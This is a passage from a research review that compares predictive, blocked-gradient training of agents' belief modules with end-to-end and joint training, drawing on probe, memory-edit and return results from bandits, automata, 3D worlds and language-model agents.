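| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | 6.27 | 2.03 | 1.78 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% accuracy | 7.10 | 4.62 | 2.30 |
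| Oracle bandit | 51.29 | 4.18 | 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 30.51 | 20.90 | 13.16 |

The blocked agent had less clutter than the end-to-end agent in every row, by a factor of 1.5 to 22. Both agents had a bottleneck of the same size, so the bottleneck alone does not explain the difference.

The errors in recovering the correct belief from each agent are less consistent. The blocked agent had the lower error in the two-armed bandit (1.77 against 5.41), the oracle bandit (0.08 against 6.45) and the cart task (0.24 against 2.35). But the end-to-end agent, which was trained on reward, had the lower error in the Tiger problem with 80% accuracy (0.08 against 0.31), the dynamic bandit with unequal payouts (0.34 against 0.93) and the dynamic bandit whose arms switch at different rates (0.04 against 0.33).

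The bandit with unequal payouts suggests one reason the blocked agent recovers the correct belief less accurately than the end-to-end agent. The first arm pays out either 10% or 90% of the time, depending on its hidden state, and the second either 40% or 60%. The second arm's state makes little difference to any forecast, so a predictive loss does little to train the encoder to track it. The KL term in the blocked agent's loss, which penalizes changes of belief, may add to the error. When Kuo and colleagues removed it, the recovery error fell from 0.93 to 0.40, close to the end-to-end agent's 0.34.

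The blocked agent's tidiness was also confined to the bottleneck. In the two-armed bandit, the clutter in its recurrent layer was 21.4, compared with 11.4 for the end-to-end agent. This is not a serious problem for someone inspecting the agent, because the policy reads only the bottleneck. But the inspector has to know which layer to read, and an agent without a bottleneck might not have a tidy belief anywhere.

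### Adding prediction and blocking the policy gradient

Blocked training differs from end-to-end training in adding a predictive loss and blocking the policy gradient. The joint agent has the predictive loss but keeps the policy gradient, so the effect of each change can be measured separately. In the two-armed bandit, adding the predictive loss reduced clutter by 4.65, and blocking the policy gradient raised it by 0.08. In the oracle bandit, adding the loss reduced clutter by 47.1, and blocking the gradient reduced it by another 1.85. Most of the improvement in these two tasks therefore came from the predictive loss. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the policy gradient does not improve the belief further and that the encoder does not need it.

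It is harder to tell whether blocking itself helps. The blocked agent had less clutter than the joint agent in eight of the nine rows of the table, which suggests a small benefit. In most rows, though, variation between runs could explain the difference. For example, the joint agent's 9.07 in the Tiger problem has a standard deviation of 10.54, so one or two bad runs may account for it.

The published means and standard deviations allow a rough test of significance, assuming five runs per agent:

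- In the two-armed bandit, the joint agent's recovery error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.77 (p ≈ 0.01).
- In the dynamic Tiger problem with 80% accuracy, its recovery error was higher, at 0.29 against 0.10 (p ≈ 0.001).
- In the dynamic bandit with unequal payouts, its clutter was higher, at 1.98 against 1.45 (p ≈ 0.02).
- In the oracle bandit, its clutter and recovery error were both higher, but neither difference is significant at the 5% level.

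The largest difference in the oracle bandit was in the output dissimilarity when the Bayes-optimal policy acts on beliefs mapped from the bottleneck. It was 0.109 higher for the joint agent, with a standard deviation of 0.010. With so many measures and tasks, a few differences would look significant by chance, but most of the clear differences favour blocking. The experiment includes only one joint agent per task, so it can't rule out that giving the policy gradient less weight would remove the difference.

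In some tasks, removing the KL term had a much larger effect than letting the policy gradient through. Without the term, the recovery error rose from 0.08 to 24.4 in the oracle bandit and from 1.77 to 4.21 in the two-armed bandit. The end-to-end agent has neither the predictive loss nor the KL term, so part of the apparent effect of prediction may come from the KL term. Testing an end-to-end agent with a similar penalty and no predictors would separate the two effects.

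These results also depend on predicting rewards. In the bandits and the cart task, as in VariBAD's grid, only rewards reveal the hidden fact, so predicting observations alone would not train an encoder to infer it. It would do so only in the Tiger problems, so these experiments provide little evidence about a module that never learns from reward in any form.

### Transfer to a changed task

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether a better belief helps when the task changes. They trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger problem with 70% accurate listening, then tested them at 80% without further training. The blocked agent's return was −15.94 ± 3.82, and the end-to-end agent's was −25.56 ± 1.80. They also trained agents on oracle bandits where the best arm was always one of the first five, then switched to bandits where it was one of the other five. The blocked agent learned the new version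 significantly faster than the end-to-end agent.

The better belief may not have caused these gains. The end-to-end agent had fallen short of the best return in both original tasks, so it may have started the new ones with a worse policy. Kuo and colleagues did not report a joint agent in either test, so the gains could come from training on prediction rather than from blocking the reward and value gradients.

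An agent can also get a good return in the changed Tiger problem without a correct belief. If the tiger stayed still, an encoder that had learned a listening accuracy of 70% would give a probability of 0.84 that the tiger is behind the indicated door after two matching sounds. The correct probability, with 80% accuracy, is 0.94. The agent would be underconfident and might listen more often than necessary, but the penalty for listening is only 1 each time.

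### Hidden automata

Allchin studied a harder case for learning from reward, in which the reward comes only at the end of the episode. The task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few hidden states as it receives symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but not the state. It earns 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

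In the parity task, the agent wins if the number of 1s is even. An agent that tracks the parity wins every game in which it chooses the last symbol and half of the others, so it wins 75% of the time. Random play wins 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the best possible score.

When Allchin trained the recurrent network in these experiments directly on the hidden state, it could represent that state perfectly. Whether it learned the state from reward depended on the learning algorithm. The next table compares two common algorithms, A2C and PPO, when every choice in an episode receives credit for the final reward. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates and limits how far the policy moves. The probe gap is a linear probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

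| Task and algorithm | Share of best score | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Parity, PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Divisibility by 3, A2C | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Divisibility by 3, PPO | 0.96 | 0.34 |

In the divisibility task, the symbols form a binary number that must be divisible by 3. When Allchin trained A2C for five times as long, its share of the best score rose to 0.95 in this task and its probe gap rose to 0.34. In the parity task, both measures stayed at the level of random play.

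Kuo and colleagues trained their policies with A2C, so their end-to-end agent's poor belief in the oracle bandit might reflect a weak algorithm as well as the absence of a predictive loss. Training the end-to-end agent with PPO instead would show how much of the difference between it and the agent with a predictive loss remains.

Some automata were hard even for PPO. In a permutation automaton, such as parity, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so no input erases information about the earlier state. In a test on 153 randomly generated automata, the agent failed the state probe on 86 of 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. It failed if the probe closed less than half the gap between always guessing the most common state and a perfect score. When Allchin used a nonlinear probe, 103 of these 106 failures remained, so they were rarely due to the state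 being stored in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

Allchin suggests that the reward carries too little information about early choices. In the parity task, a single random symbol later in the episode makes an even and an odd total equally likely, whatever the agent did before. For a policy that doesn't yet react to the later symbols, an early choice can affect the expected reward only if the agent also controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the probability of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the policy gets almost no useful gradient from its early choices. A trained policy can avoid this by reacting to later symbols, so the argument explains why learning is slow to start but does not prove that it must fail.

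A predictive loss can provide feedback at every step, but it helps only if the observations depend on the hidden state. Training the network to predict the emitted symbols did not help in the parity and divisibility-by-3 tasks, because the symbols are random. Allchin therefore gave the agent an extra signal that revealed the state on some steps and was random on the others. The results below are from a divisibility-by-5 task.

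| Signal and training | Share of best score | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Signal never reveals the state, predictive loss | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Signal reveals it on 10% of steps, no predictive loss | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Signal reveals it on 10% of steps, predictive loss | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the predictive loss itself, which raised the probe gap from 0.38 to 0.47, about as high as training on the true state would take it. The loss mattered more in episodes longer than any in training, where it raised the share of the best score from 0.61 to 0.80. Task gradients also reached the network in all these agents, so none of them used blocked training, and the last two rows compare joint with end-to-end training.

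The policy did not necessarily use the state found in its memory. In seven policies trained with an auxiliary loss, edits to the decoded state produced the matching action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. In five policies trained only on reward, in a task where the sequence had to end with 101, edits to the decoded state worked in 4% to 47% of cases, and two of the five responded no more to them than to random edits.

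These tasks test memory and calculation rather than the handling of uncertainty. The symbols the agent has seen determine the state exactly, so the correct belief always gives one state a probability of 1. An agent could pass the state probe without being able to represent a probability of 0.7. The same is true of the basic T-Maze, but the Tiger problems and the dynamic bandits require the agent to weigh uncertain evidence.

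### From small tasks to larger agents

Researchers studying a larger agent have to rule out the same problems, such as a weak learning algorithm or a probe that finds a state the policy ignores, but they usually have no known correct belief to check against.

The success of blocked training is less certain to carry over, because the tasks of Kuo and colleagues contain almost nothing to predict that doesn't also matter for reward. A module that predicts well in them has learned what the policy needs, and prediction and reward rarely favour different facts, as they do in the one-bit memory example. When Kuo and colleagues varied the size of the bottleneck in the oracle bandit, one or two dimensions gave poor beliefs and low returns, but all larger sizes tested, up to 32, worked about equally well. That may not hold for a stream of images, which contains far more to predict.

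Some difficulties found in the small networks persist in larger ones. Allchin repeated the automaton tests on pretrained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. After brief further training on the true state, the models recovered 52% to 57% of the achievable accuracy in the divisibility-by-5 task when episodes lasted 8 steps, but 17% to 19% when they lasted 24. At 24 steps, the largest model did no better than the smallest. Allchin trained each model only once at each episode length, and longer training might have helped.

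## What can be read from agents in visually rich worlds

In a simulated 3D world, researchers usually cannot compute the correct belief state, because there are too many possible layouts and the observations are images with thousands of pixels. They can still look up the true state in the simulator, so they train probes to read particular facts from the agent's memory, such as where the agent is or where it last saw an object.

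A successful probe shows that a fact can be read from an agent's memory, but not whether the fact is there because of training with blocked gradients, or whether the policy uses it. Researchers can test the effect of blocking by running the same probe on a matched agent with joint or end-to-end training. To test whether the policy uses the fact, they can edit the agent's memory and see whether its behavior changes. Each of the main studies lacks at least one of these checks.

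### Position, uncertainty and layout

Guo and colleagues tested their predictive modules in four environments from DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D worlds that the agent sees in the first person. Two were single rooms, one was a maze and one was a hilly natural terrain. A probe with two hidden layers used the memory and the agent's starting position to predict the agent's current position on a coarse grid and which of four directions it faced.

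The table gives the probe's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A uniform guess would have a loss of about 6 in the terrain. The table includes only the contrastive modules that received the agent's actions.

| Environment | Frame prediction | Contrastive, 1 step ahead | Contrastive, up to 30 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, fixed objects | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
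| Room, random objects | 0.52 | 2.27 | 0.69 |
| Maze | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Terrain | 1.83 | 3.35 | 1.59 |

A loss of 0.12 is equivalent to giving the correct position and direction a probability of 0.89 every time, and a loss of 1.59 to a probability of 0.20. The memories therefore tracked position well in simple surroundings and much less precisely in the terrain. Predicting 30 steps ahead made a large difference to the contrastive modules. The best contrastive module's advantage over frame prediction in the terrain is less certain, because Guo and colleagues ran each method only twice and the results varied by more than the difference between the two methods.

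A high loss in the second room does not necessarily mean that the agent's memory is poor. The room is almost square, and only faint pulses of light on the walls distinguish one direction from the opposite one. Splitting probability evenly between two mirror-image positions gives a loss of at least 0.69, so a memory that tracked everything except the lights could account for much of the loss.

Other tests tracked the probe's uncertainty over time. In a small grid where the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch around itself, the probe's forecast at first covered much of the room, excluding only the positions that past moves had made impossible. When the agent saw the top wall at step 32, the forecast narrowed to three neighbouring states, then to one after another 20 steps. In a 3D world with two parallel hallways, the forecast covered both until the agent could see out of the exit.

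A broad forecast is weak evidence by itself, because a probe on an empty memory would also produce one. The better evidence is that the forecast narrowed when an informative observation arrived and then stayed narrow.

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, decoded whole maps. Their Random City is a plane with coloured boxes for buildings, which change in every episode. A hand-written policy walked between random locations, and a recurrent memory was trained only to predict the first-person views. A separate decoder then produced a top-down map of the city from this memory. When a new building came into view, it appeared on the decoded map and stayed there after the agent turned away.

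Probes decoded position most accurately when the predictive loss was contrastive, but the maps they decoded were poor. A generative loss gave the best maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that a contrastive module can identify the real observation from an accurate estimate of location, without information about the layout.

With every loss, predicting further ahead helped up to a point. The last few frames almost determine the next one, so a next-frame loss sends very little gradient into the longer-term memory. The squared error of the maps fell from about 160 with the contrastive loss and one-step prediction to about 117 with a generative loss, predictions up to 12 steps ahead, and a memory that compresses new information into what it already holds.

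Another memory stored a separate vector for every past time step. It almost certainly contained the layout, but the decoder recovered worse maps from it than from the compressive memory. A complete record of the past is a sufficient summary in theory, but someone inspecting the agent would still have to work out the belief from it.

### Objects that the forecasts don't need

Guo and colleagues concluded that their modules' memories held no information about where objects were in the room and the maze where objects moved between episodes. The object probe's loss was nearly the same for every training method, at 0.48 to 0.50 in the room and 0.32 to 0.33 in the maze. The loss was only about 0.04 in the room with fixed objects, but there the probe could memorise the positions.

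This failure matters because the room comes from a DeepMind Lab level about collecting good objects. An agent in that level would most need to remember the objects, but they take up a small part of the image and have little effect on later views.

To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues built two versions of a small room with two objects in random places. In one version the objects did nothing, while in the other, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting position, which changed the whole view.

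| Predictive loss | Objects do nothing | Objects teleport the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| Contrastive, no actions | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| Contrastive, with actions | 0.164 | 0.086 |

The probe could locate objects that did nothing only while they were in view, but when the objects teleported the agent, the memory retained their positions after the agent had turned away. The memory also reflected negative evidence, so looking at an empty part of the room narrowed down where an unseen object could be.

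Predictive training therefore keeps a fact according to how much it changes future observations, as in the one-bit memory example. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy, so their experiments do not show whether task gradients would have made the memory retain the objects.

### MERLIN

*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) introduces an agent called MERLIN. At each step, its predictor forecasts a vector z, corrects the forecast with the new observation and stores the result in a memory table. The vector z has 200 numbers, compared with about 10,000 in the raw input. The predictor learns to reconstruct the image, the agent's movement, its last action and reward, and any text instruction. The policy reads z and the table through a stop-gradient.

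MERLIN blocks the policy loss's gradients from reaching the predictor, but not the value loss's. The vector z is also trained to predict the return, and the policy's training uses this prediction as its value estimate. The policy also has its own recurrent network, which learns from the policy loss, so someone who inspected only the predictor could miss part of what the agent remembers.

In the largest navigation task, the agent had 90 seconds to reach a goal as often as it could in a new set of rooms, restarting from a random place each time. A probe on MERLIN's predictor located the goal to within 1.67 units on average, on a grid of 15 × 15 units, and became more accurate with each visit. Probes on two end-to-end agents, one with an LSTM and one with both an LSTM and an external memory table, were less accurate.

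That comparison favours prediction but was not closely matched. The probe on MERLIN received 1,912 numbers, compared with 512 for the LSTM agent. MERLIN also reached the goal more than twice as often, which gave it more evidence about where the goal was. Its memory table also kept a running summary of what happened after each stored z. In a task about objects with hidden values, a probe using this summary classified whether an object had turned out to be good with 93% accuracy, compared with 63% from z alone.

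A three-phase task showed most clearly what prediction adds. The agent first collected apples in a T-shaped maze, where it could see an object in the room at the end of each arm. It then collected more apples in a long corridor. Finally, it returned to the maze, where a glass box displayed one of the two objects, and had one chance to choose the arm with that object. MERLIN learned this task, while the end-to-end agents chose at random.

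The objects had no effect on MERLIN's reward when it saw them. They became relevant more than 20 steps later, and training carried gradients back only 20 steps, so a policy loss at the final choice could not have taught the memory to store them. The predictive loss still trained the memory to store them. At the start of the last phase, a probe could decode the correct arm almost perfectly from the predictor's memory reads.

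The policy's own memory reads also support this. When the glass box came into view, the policy read most strongly from the memory row that MERLIN had stored while approaching the same object. This suggests that the stored memory guided the policy's choice, but Wayne and colleagues did not edit the memory to see whether the choice would change.

MERLIN performed well. The next table gives the average number of goal visits in 90 seconds for four navigation tasks, with the scores of two professional game testers for comparison.

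| Task | MERLIN | End-to-end, LSTM | End-to-end, memory table | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| No skyline | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Large | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Doors that open and close | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

Part of this advantage came from the short training window. When Wayne and colleagues made the window ten times longer for the end-to-end agents, those agents scored higher but still below MERLIN.

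They also tested the stop-gradient itself by letting the policy gradient into z or into the memory, which made no obvious difference to performance in the standard navigation task. They had included the block to find out whether a memory could work without policy gradients, not to raise the score. The comparison is direct, but it covers only one task. They did not report whether the probes worked equally well on both versions, which would have tested the readability argument.

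The value gradient mattered more. Wayne and colleagues trained a version of the agent whose predictor did not predict return, and gave the policy a separate value estimate. This blocked both the policy and value gradients from reaching the predictor, although it still learned to reconstruct the last reward. This version learned more slowly or reached a lower final score than the full agent.

The MERLIN experiments also varied the weight on the return prediction. At very low weights, z became insensitive to reward, and at very high weights, to the other inputs. Performance fell sharply at both extremes. The predictor produced its clearest forecasts of the next image at low weights, but the agent with the clearest forecasts did not earn the most reward, so the best weight for inspecting MERLIN's image predictions differs from the best weight for performance.

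### Decoding maps while the policy learns

Gregor and colleagues also added their generative model to agents that learned from reward. Gradients from both the policy and predictive losses reached these agents' recurrent memory, so the training was joint. The paper's results are relevant to blocked training only in Random City, which had no reward.

In DeepMind Lab tasks and in a world of movable blocks, the joint agents learned faster than end-to-end agents with the same kind of memory. In the block world, the agent learned to build stairs and towers to reach food on cliffs and at random heights. The predictive loss reduced running speed by only 20% to 40%. Gregor and colleagues plotted the best learning curves from a range of settings, with at least three runs for each, so the comparison shows what each agent could do after tuning.

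The maps, however, became less reliable, and the decoder's error varied widely during training. Gregor and colleagues concluded that training the memory together with the agent made it harder either to form a map or to decode one. In a large natural terrain, an agent with an LSTM memory kept an approximate map, but places it had not seen for a while gradually faded from it.

This result could be evidence for blocking, but its cause remains open because the researchers did not train a blocked agent. They name policy gradients as one possible cause, along with two others that would also affect a blocked agent. The policy keeps changing, so the memory trains on different experience, and the format of the memory may change faster than the decoder can follow.

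In the DeepMind Lab tasks, predicting further ahead improved the agent's representation of the map but did not increase return. Gregor and colleagues point out that landmarks on the horizon were always visible in these tasks, so the agent could find the goal without a map.

### Maps and plans in agents trained on reward

Agents can also form maps without a predictive loss. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents with no camera or touch sensor to reach a given point in 3D copies of real houses. At each step, an LSTM received only the goal's coordinates and the agent's position and heading, and it learned from a reward for approaching and reaching the goal.

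These agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never visited. Their path efficiency, which counts failures as zero and otherwise compares the shortest path with the one taken, was 62.9%. A simple wall-following rule that was always given the better way round scored 46%.

Several kinds of information were readable from the LSTM:

- A linear probe detected whether the last move had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy. A probe on just ten of the 3,072 memory units was 96% accurate.
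- A decoder network drew a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the predicted and true free space, divided by their combined area, averaged 32.5%. For an untrained LSTM that followed the same paths, it was 12.5%.
- Another network recovered the agent's past positions, but with larger errors for detours that had looped back on themselves.

The last result fits the theory that reward training discards what the task doesn't need, such as a dead end the agent has already left.

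To test whether the maps were usable, Wijmans and colleagues took an agent's memory after it had reached its goal and gave it to a second agent, trained separately to navigate with such memories. The second agent made the same journey with a path efficiency of 85.0%, cutting out the first agent's detours. About 13 points of the improvement came from the memory itself, since a second agent that started with an empty memory also did better than the first. The transplanted memory worked equally well for the journey back.

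The second policy learned to use this information, which shows that a policy can do so. The evidence about the original policy is less specific. When Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to the latest observation, it almost never succeeded, and its performance improved as they lengthened the memory to about 1,000 steps. It clearly used its long memory, though perhaps not in the form of the floor plan that the decoder produced.

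Their result for agents with a depth camera is more relevant to visually rich worlds. When they repeated the decoding with these agents, they did not find conclusive evidence of maps. They suspect that reward produces a map only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see a doorway has less need to remember where the doorway is. A predictive loss might still require a map, as it did in Random City, but nobody has compared reward-based and predictive training in the same houses.

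The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues provides stronger evidence that a reward-trained policy uses what a probe reads, because editing the agent's decoded plans changed its route. The plans appeared during training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. Its planning resembled a search that works forward from the current position and backward from the targets at once. However, a Sokoban player can see the whole board, so these plans are not beliefs about a hidden state. The result shows that reward alone can produce readable and useful structure, but it does not test how well a memory trained this way represents uncertainty.

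The next table compares the controls in these studies.

| Study | What trained the memory | Comparison for the probes | Evidence that the policy used the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Prediction | Other predictive losses | No learned policy |
| Gregor and colleagues, Random City | Prediction | Other predictive losses and memories | No learned policy |
| Gregor and colleagues, with reward | Prediction, policy and value losses | No blocked agent | None |
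| Wayne and colleagues | Prediction and value loss | End-to-end agents, not closely matched | Memory reads fit the behaviour |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Policy and value losses | Untrained network | Shorter memories hurt, and transplants helped a second agent |
| Bush and colleagues | Policy and value losses | Probes on the observations | Edits changed the route |

None of the studies in visually rich worlds ran the same probe on both an agent with blocked gradients and one trained jointly. Kuo and colleagues made that comparison in small tasks, where the predictive loss accounted for most of the improvement and blocking for little of it. The results from richer worlds are consistent with that pattern but cannot confirm it.

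### A robot with a separate belief module

*Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel, 2026) adds a belief module to a robot controller that works from camera images and written instructions. The module combines its previous belief with the last few frames, actions and sensor readings. It learns to predict encodings of the frames one and five steps ahead, and to infer from two successive beliefs which action came between them. A policy then learns to reproduce recorded actions from the belief and a language model's description of the goal.

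Bagaria and colleagues' work does not count as evidence for a stop-gradient, although it resembles blocked training in that the belief module trains first and the policy afterwards. They do not state whether the policy's loss can still change the belief module in the second stage, and they later fine-tuned both parts on recordings from a real robot.

The robot had to move two similar objects in turn, with the first hidden from view after it had been put down. The full system succeeded in 77.5% of 40 episodes, while the same policy without any belief succeeded in 32.5%. This effect is large, but it compares an agent with a long memory to one without. An agent whose memory had learned from the policy's loss might have done as well. Smaller differences are uncertain. Adding a random component to the belief, for example, raised success from 57.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two episodes.

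Bagaria and colleagues sampled pairs of beliefs and compared their similarity with what happened next, rather than probing the belief for particular facts such as where the hidden object was. Similar beliefs tended to precede similar images (a correlation of 0.78) and similar actions (0.87), as they should if the belief is good. But two moments that look alike also tend to have similar futures, so the correlations might arise from the current camera view alone. Comparing moments that look the same but have different histories would separate the two explanations.

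### When a better probe is not a better handle on behaviour

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of hidden fact, what an agent is trying to do. They trained sequence models on recordings of expert agents that visited coloured cells in a set order. The models learned to predict each expert's next action and next observation, with a separate weight on the observation loss. The recordings contained no subgoal labels or rewards. The inputs were grid positions or a simulated robot's body readings, so these worlds were not visually rich.

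In the grid world, linear probes on a six-layer transformer identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards. Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a small linear adjustment for each subgoal to steer the frozen model towards it. Although probes on the last layer became less accurate when the transformer had trained for more than 100,000 steps, the adjustments generally worked better on new sequences of subgoals after longer training.

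The last layer may lose the subgoal because it outputs the next action, which no longer requires the subgoal. A declining probe score in one layer does not mean that the whole model has lost the information. Probes worked well from the middle layers to the end, but the adjustments worked best in the middle, not where the probes worked best.

A second network was then trained to discover such adjustments without labels. When the sequence model stayed frozen, this network learned to switch adjustments when the expert's subgoal changed. When both trained together, it usually switched only once, at the start. This resembles an argument for protecting a predictive model from later training, but neither case involved a reward gradient. The jointly trained version also skipped the pretraining, so joint training alone may not explain the difference.

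Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that has good information but acts poorly. The agent, an open language model called gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a text grid. The prompt showed the entire grid at every step, so the task required no memory. The model wrote out its reasoning, then chose one of four moves.

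Before the reasoning, probes predicted with 100% accuracy whether the agent had the key, in states that were not in their training data. They predicted the agent's exact cell only 35% of the time but were within one cell 95.5% of the time. After the reasoning, these figures fell to 89.5%, 13% and 61%.

Okcu and colleagues measured how well actions fitted the decoded beliefs. For each move, they took the estimated value of the cell it would lead to and averaged this over the decoded belief. The belief–action gap is the average for the best move minus the average for the model's chosen move. In states that were new to the probes, the mean gap fell from 0.316 before the reasoning to 0.199 after it. The decoded beliefs had become less certain over the same period, so the better actions did not come from a sharper decoded belief.

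The size of the gap depends on the estimated values, which Okcu and colleagues inferred from the model's own choices. Those values predicted its moves in new cases only 29% of the time before the reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The model's direct answers about the grid provide separate evidence. In 161 cases its preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one during the reasoning, and in 66 of these it still correctly answered all six questions about the current state.

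Attempts to control the model through its activations mostly failed. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of the reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time. Adding a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct made the model switch to that choice in at least 90% of cases when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.95. At 0.95 or above, the model switched in 62.5% of cases.

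These edits targeted the choice of move, not the belief about the grid, so their failure does not show that the model did not use its beliefs. A language model can also get the same information from many other sources, including the prompt and the rest of its reasoning. An agent with a separate belief module can be easier to test. If its policy head has no memory of its own and reads only the belief vector, replacing that vector replaces all the policy's information about the past.

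## Task performance when everything is trained from scratch

A readable belief module is of limited use if the agent built on it performs badly. The most direct way to measure how much blocking the gradients hurts performance is to train the belief module and policy head from random parameters in the same run, then compare the return with that of an agent whose task gradients also shape the module. In small tasks, Kuo and colleagues' blocked agent did at least as well as their end-to-end agent. Results from larger tasks are more mixed, and the blocked agents that succeed often get information about reward in another way.

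### An image encoder trained without reward

The few researchers who had already tried detaching an image encoder from the reward loss had found that return fell. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this in most of the environments they tested. They blocked task gradients from a convolutional encoder, the part of the agent that turns each image into a small grid of features. Their predictive loss, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), trains the encoder to recognise which observation followed which:

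1. Draw a batch of observations, and shift the images by a few pixels in random directions.
2. Encode each image, compress the result into a short code, and use a small network to predict the code of the observation k steps later.
3. Encode the observations that really came k steps later, using a slow-moving copy of the encoder.
4. Score every prediction against every later code in the batch, and update the encoder so that each prediction scores highest against its own successor.

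If lᵢⱼ is the score of prediction i against later code j, the loss for prediction i is

L = −log [exp(lᵢᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(lᵢⱼ)]

With 512 observations in the batch, an encoder that had learned nothing would have a loss of ln 512, or about 6.2. The loss uses neither rewards nor actions.

In six simulated-robot tasks, the blocked agent did about as well as the end-to-end agent or better. It learned much faster in a task that gave reward only once a pole stood upright. Stooke and colleagues also trained a joint agent in DeepMind Lab and Atari games.

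One DeepMind Lab level was a maze with a new layout in every episode. The agent rarely saw the goal, and the blocked agent did slightly worse than the end-to-end one. Stooke and colleagues then trained the encoder more often on scenes linked to reward, in proportion to 1 + R, where R is a discounted sum of absolute rewards. Reaching the goal was worth 10, so the encoder trained on a scene just before it about 11 times as often as on a scene with no reward. With this change the blocked agent overtook the end-to-end agent and came close to the joint one. No task gradient reached the encoder, but reward still influenced what it learned by changing how often it trained on each scene.

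In a laser-tag level, the agent often saw opponents but almost never tagged one by chance. The end-to-end agent's average score stayed at zero, while the blocked agent learned to play. Doubling the number of encoder updates raised the blocked agent's score to the joint agent's level.

The blocked agent matched the end-to-end agent in five of eight Atari games and did worse in the other three, most clearly in Breakout and Space Invaders. Joint training raised the scores in those two games. The joint agent did at least as well as the blocked one in both games, in the maze and in laser tag. The gains over end-to-end training came from prediction, and blocking the gradients did not improve return.

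Tests on Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, suggest that the encoder responded too little to the ball. Stooke and colleagues trained encoders on recorded play and mapped which parts of the screen produced the strongest activations. A poorly performing encoder relied heavily on the paddle to tell observations apart. When they changed the training, partly by filling each batch with runs of neighbouring frames, the encoder had to make finer distinctions and focused near the ball, as an end-to-end encoder did. In some games, however, end-to-end encoders also responded to potentially distracting features such as the score display.

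Most of the encoders trained on recordings identified the right successor among hundreds of candidates well over 90% of the time. Across environments, however, this accuracy did not correlate strongly with return relative to end-to-end training. A low contrastive loss is therefore poor evidence that an encoder has kept the information the policy needs.

These experiments concern image processing rather than memory. In DeepMind Lab, an LSTM between the encoder and the policy still learned from task gradients, so reward shaped its memory. The Atari agents had no memory beyond the last four frames.

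### Letting an imitation loss into the memory

Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs*, studied the memory and argued against blocking gradients to it. Their agents learned to copy an expert instead of learning from a given reward. A discriminator network estimates the probability D that a summary and action came from the expert, and the agent's reward is −log(1 − D). This reward is 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9.

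Gangwani and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots, such as a walker and a humanoid. They removed the velocity readings, so the agent had to work out its speed from past observations. They supplied 50 expert demonstrations per task and compared three ways of training the recurrent belief module.

| Agent | Predictive losses | Does the imitation loss train the memory? |
|---|---|---|
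| Task-agnostic | Next observation | No |
| Without prediction | None | Yes |
| Full | Past and future observations and the actions between them, 1 and 5 steps away | Yes |

The task-agnostic agent, which corresponds to blocked training, scored well with the four-legged "ant" and the "half-cheetah" but poorly with the "walker" and the one-legged "hopper". The full agent was consistently better, so Gangwani and colleagues concluded that the memory should also learn from the task.

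The comparison does not isolate the effect of the task gradient, because the full agent also had richer predictive losses. In a separate test on two robots, adding five-step predictions to the one-step predictions made learning faster and raised the final return. Some of the blocked agent's deficit may therefore come from predicting only one step ahead. Testing a blocked agent with all the predictive losses would have isolated the gradient's effect.

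The evidence that prediction helps is stronger. The full agent beat the version without prediction in most tasks. It also beat a separate design in which a recurrent policy learned its memory from the imitation reward alone. On the humanoid, the full agent scored 4,382 and the recurrent policy scored 2,761, while the expert scored about 4,800. On the walker, they scored 4,038 and 3,188. Gangwani and colleagues then made the walker a harder test of memory by removing its position readings and leaving only its velocities, and the gap widened to 4,199 against 1,539.

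An imitation loss may also train a belief better than reward does. Gangwani and colleagues consider ordinary reward generally too weak to train a rich belief, and expect a stronger signal from comparison with an expert. But their loss, unlike reward, can lead the memory to discard information, because similar summaries of the expert's and the agent's histories are harder for the discriminator to tell apart. They added the predictive losses partly to prevent this.

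### Stronger end-to-end baselines

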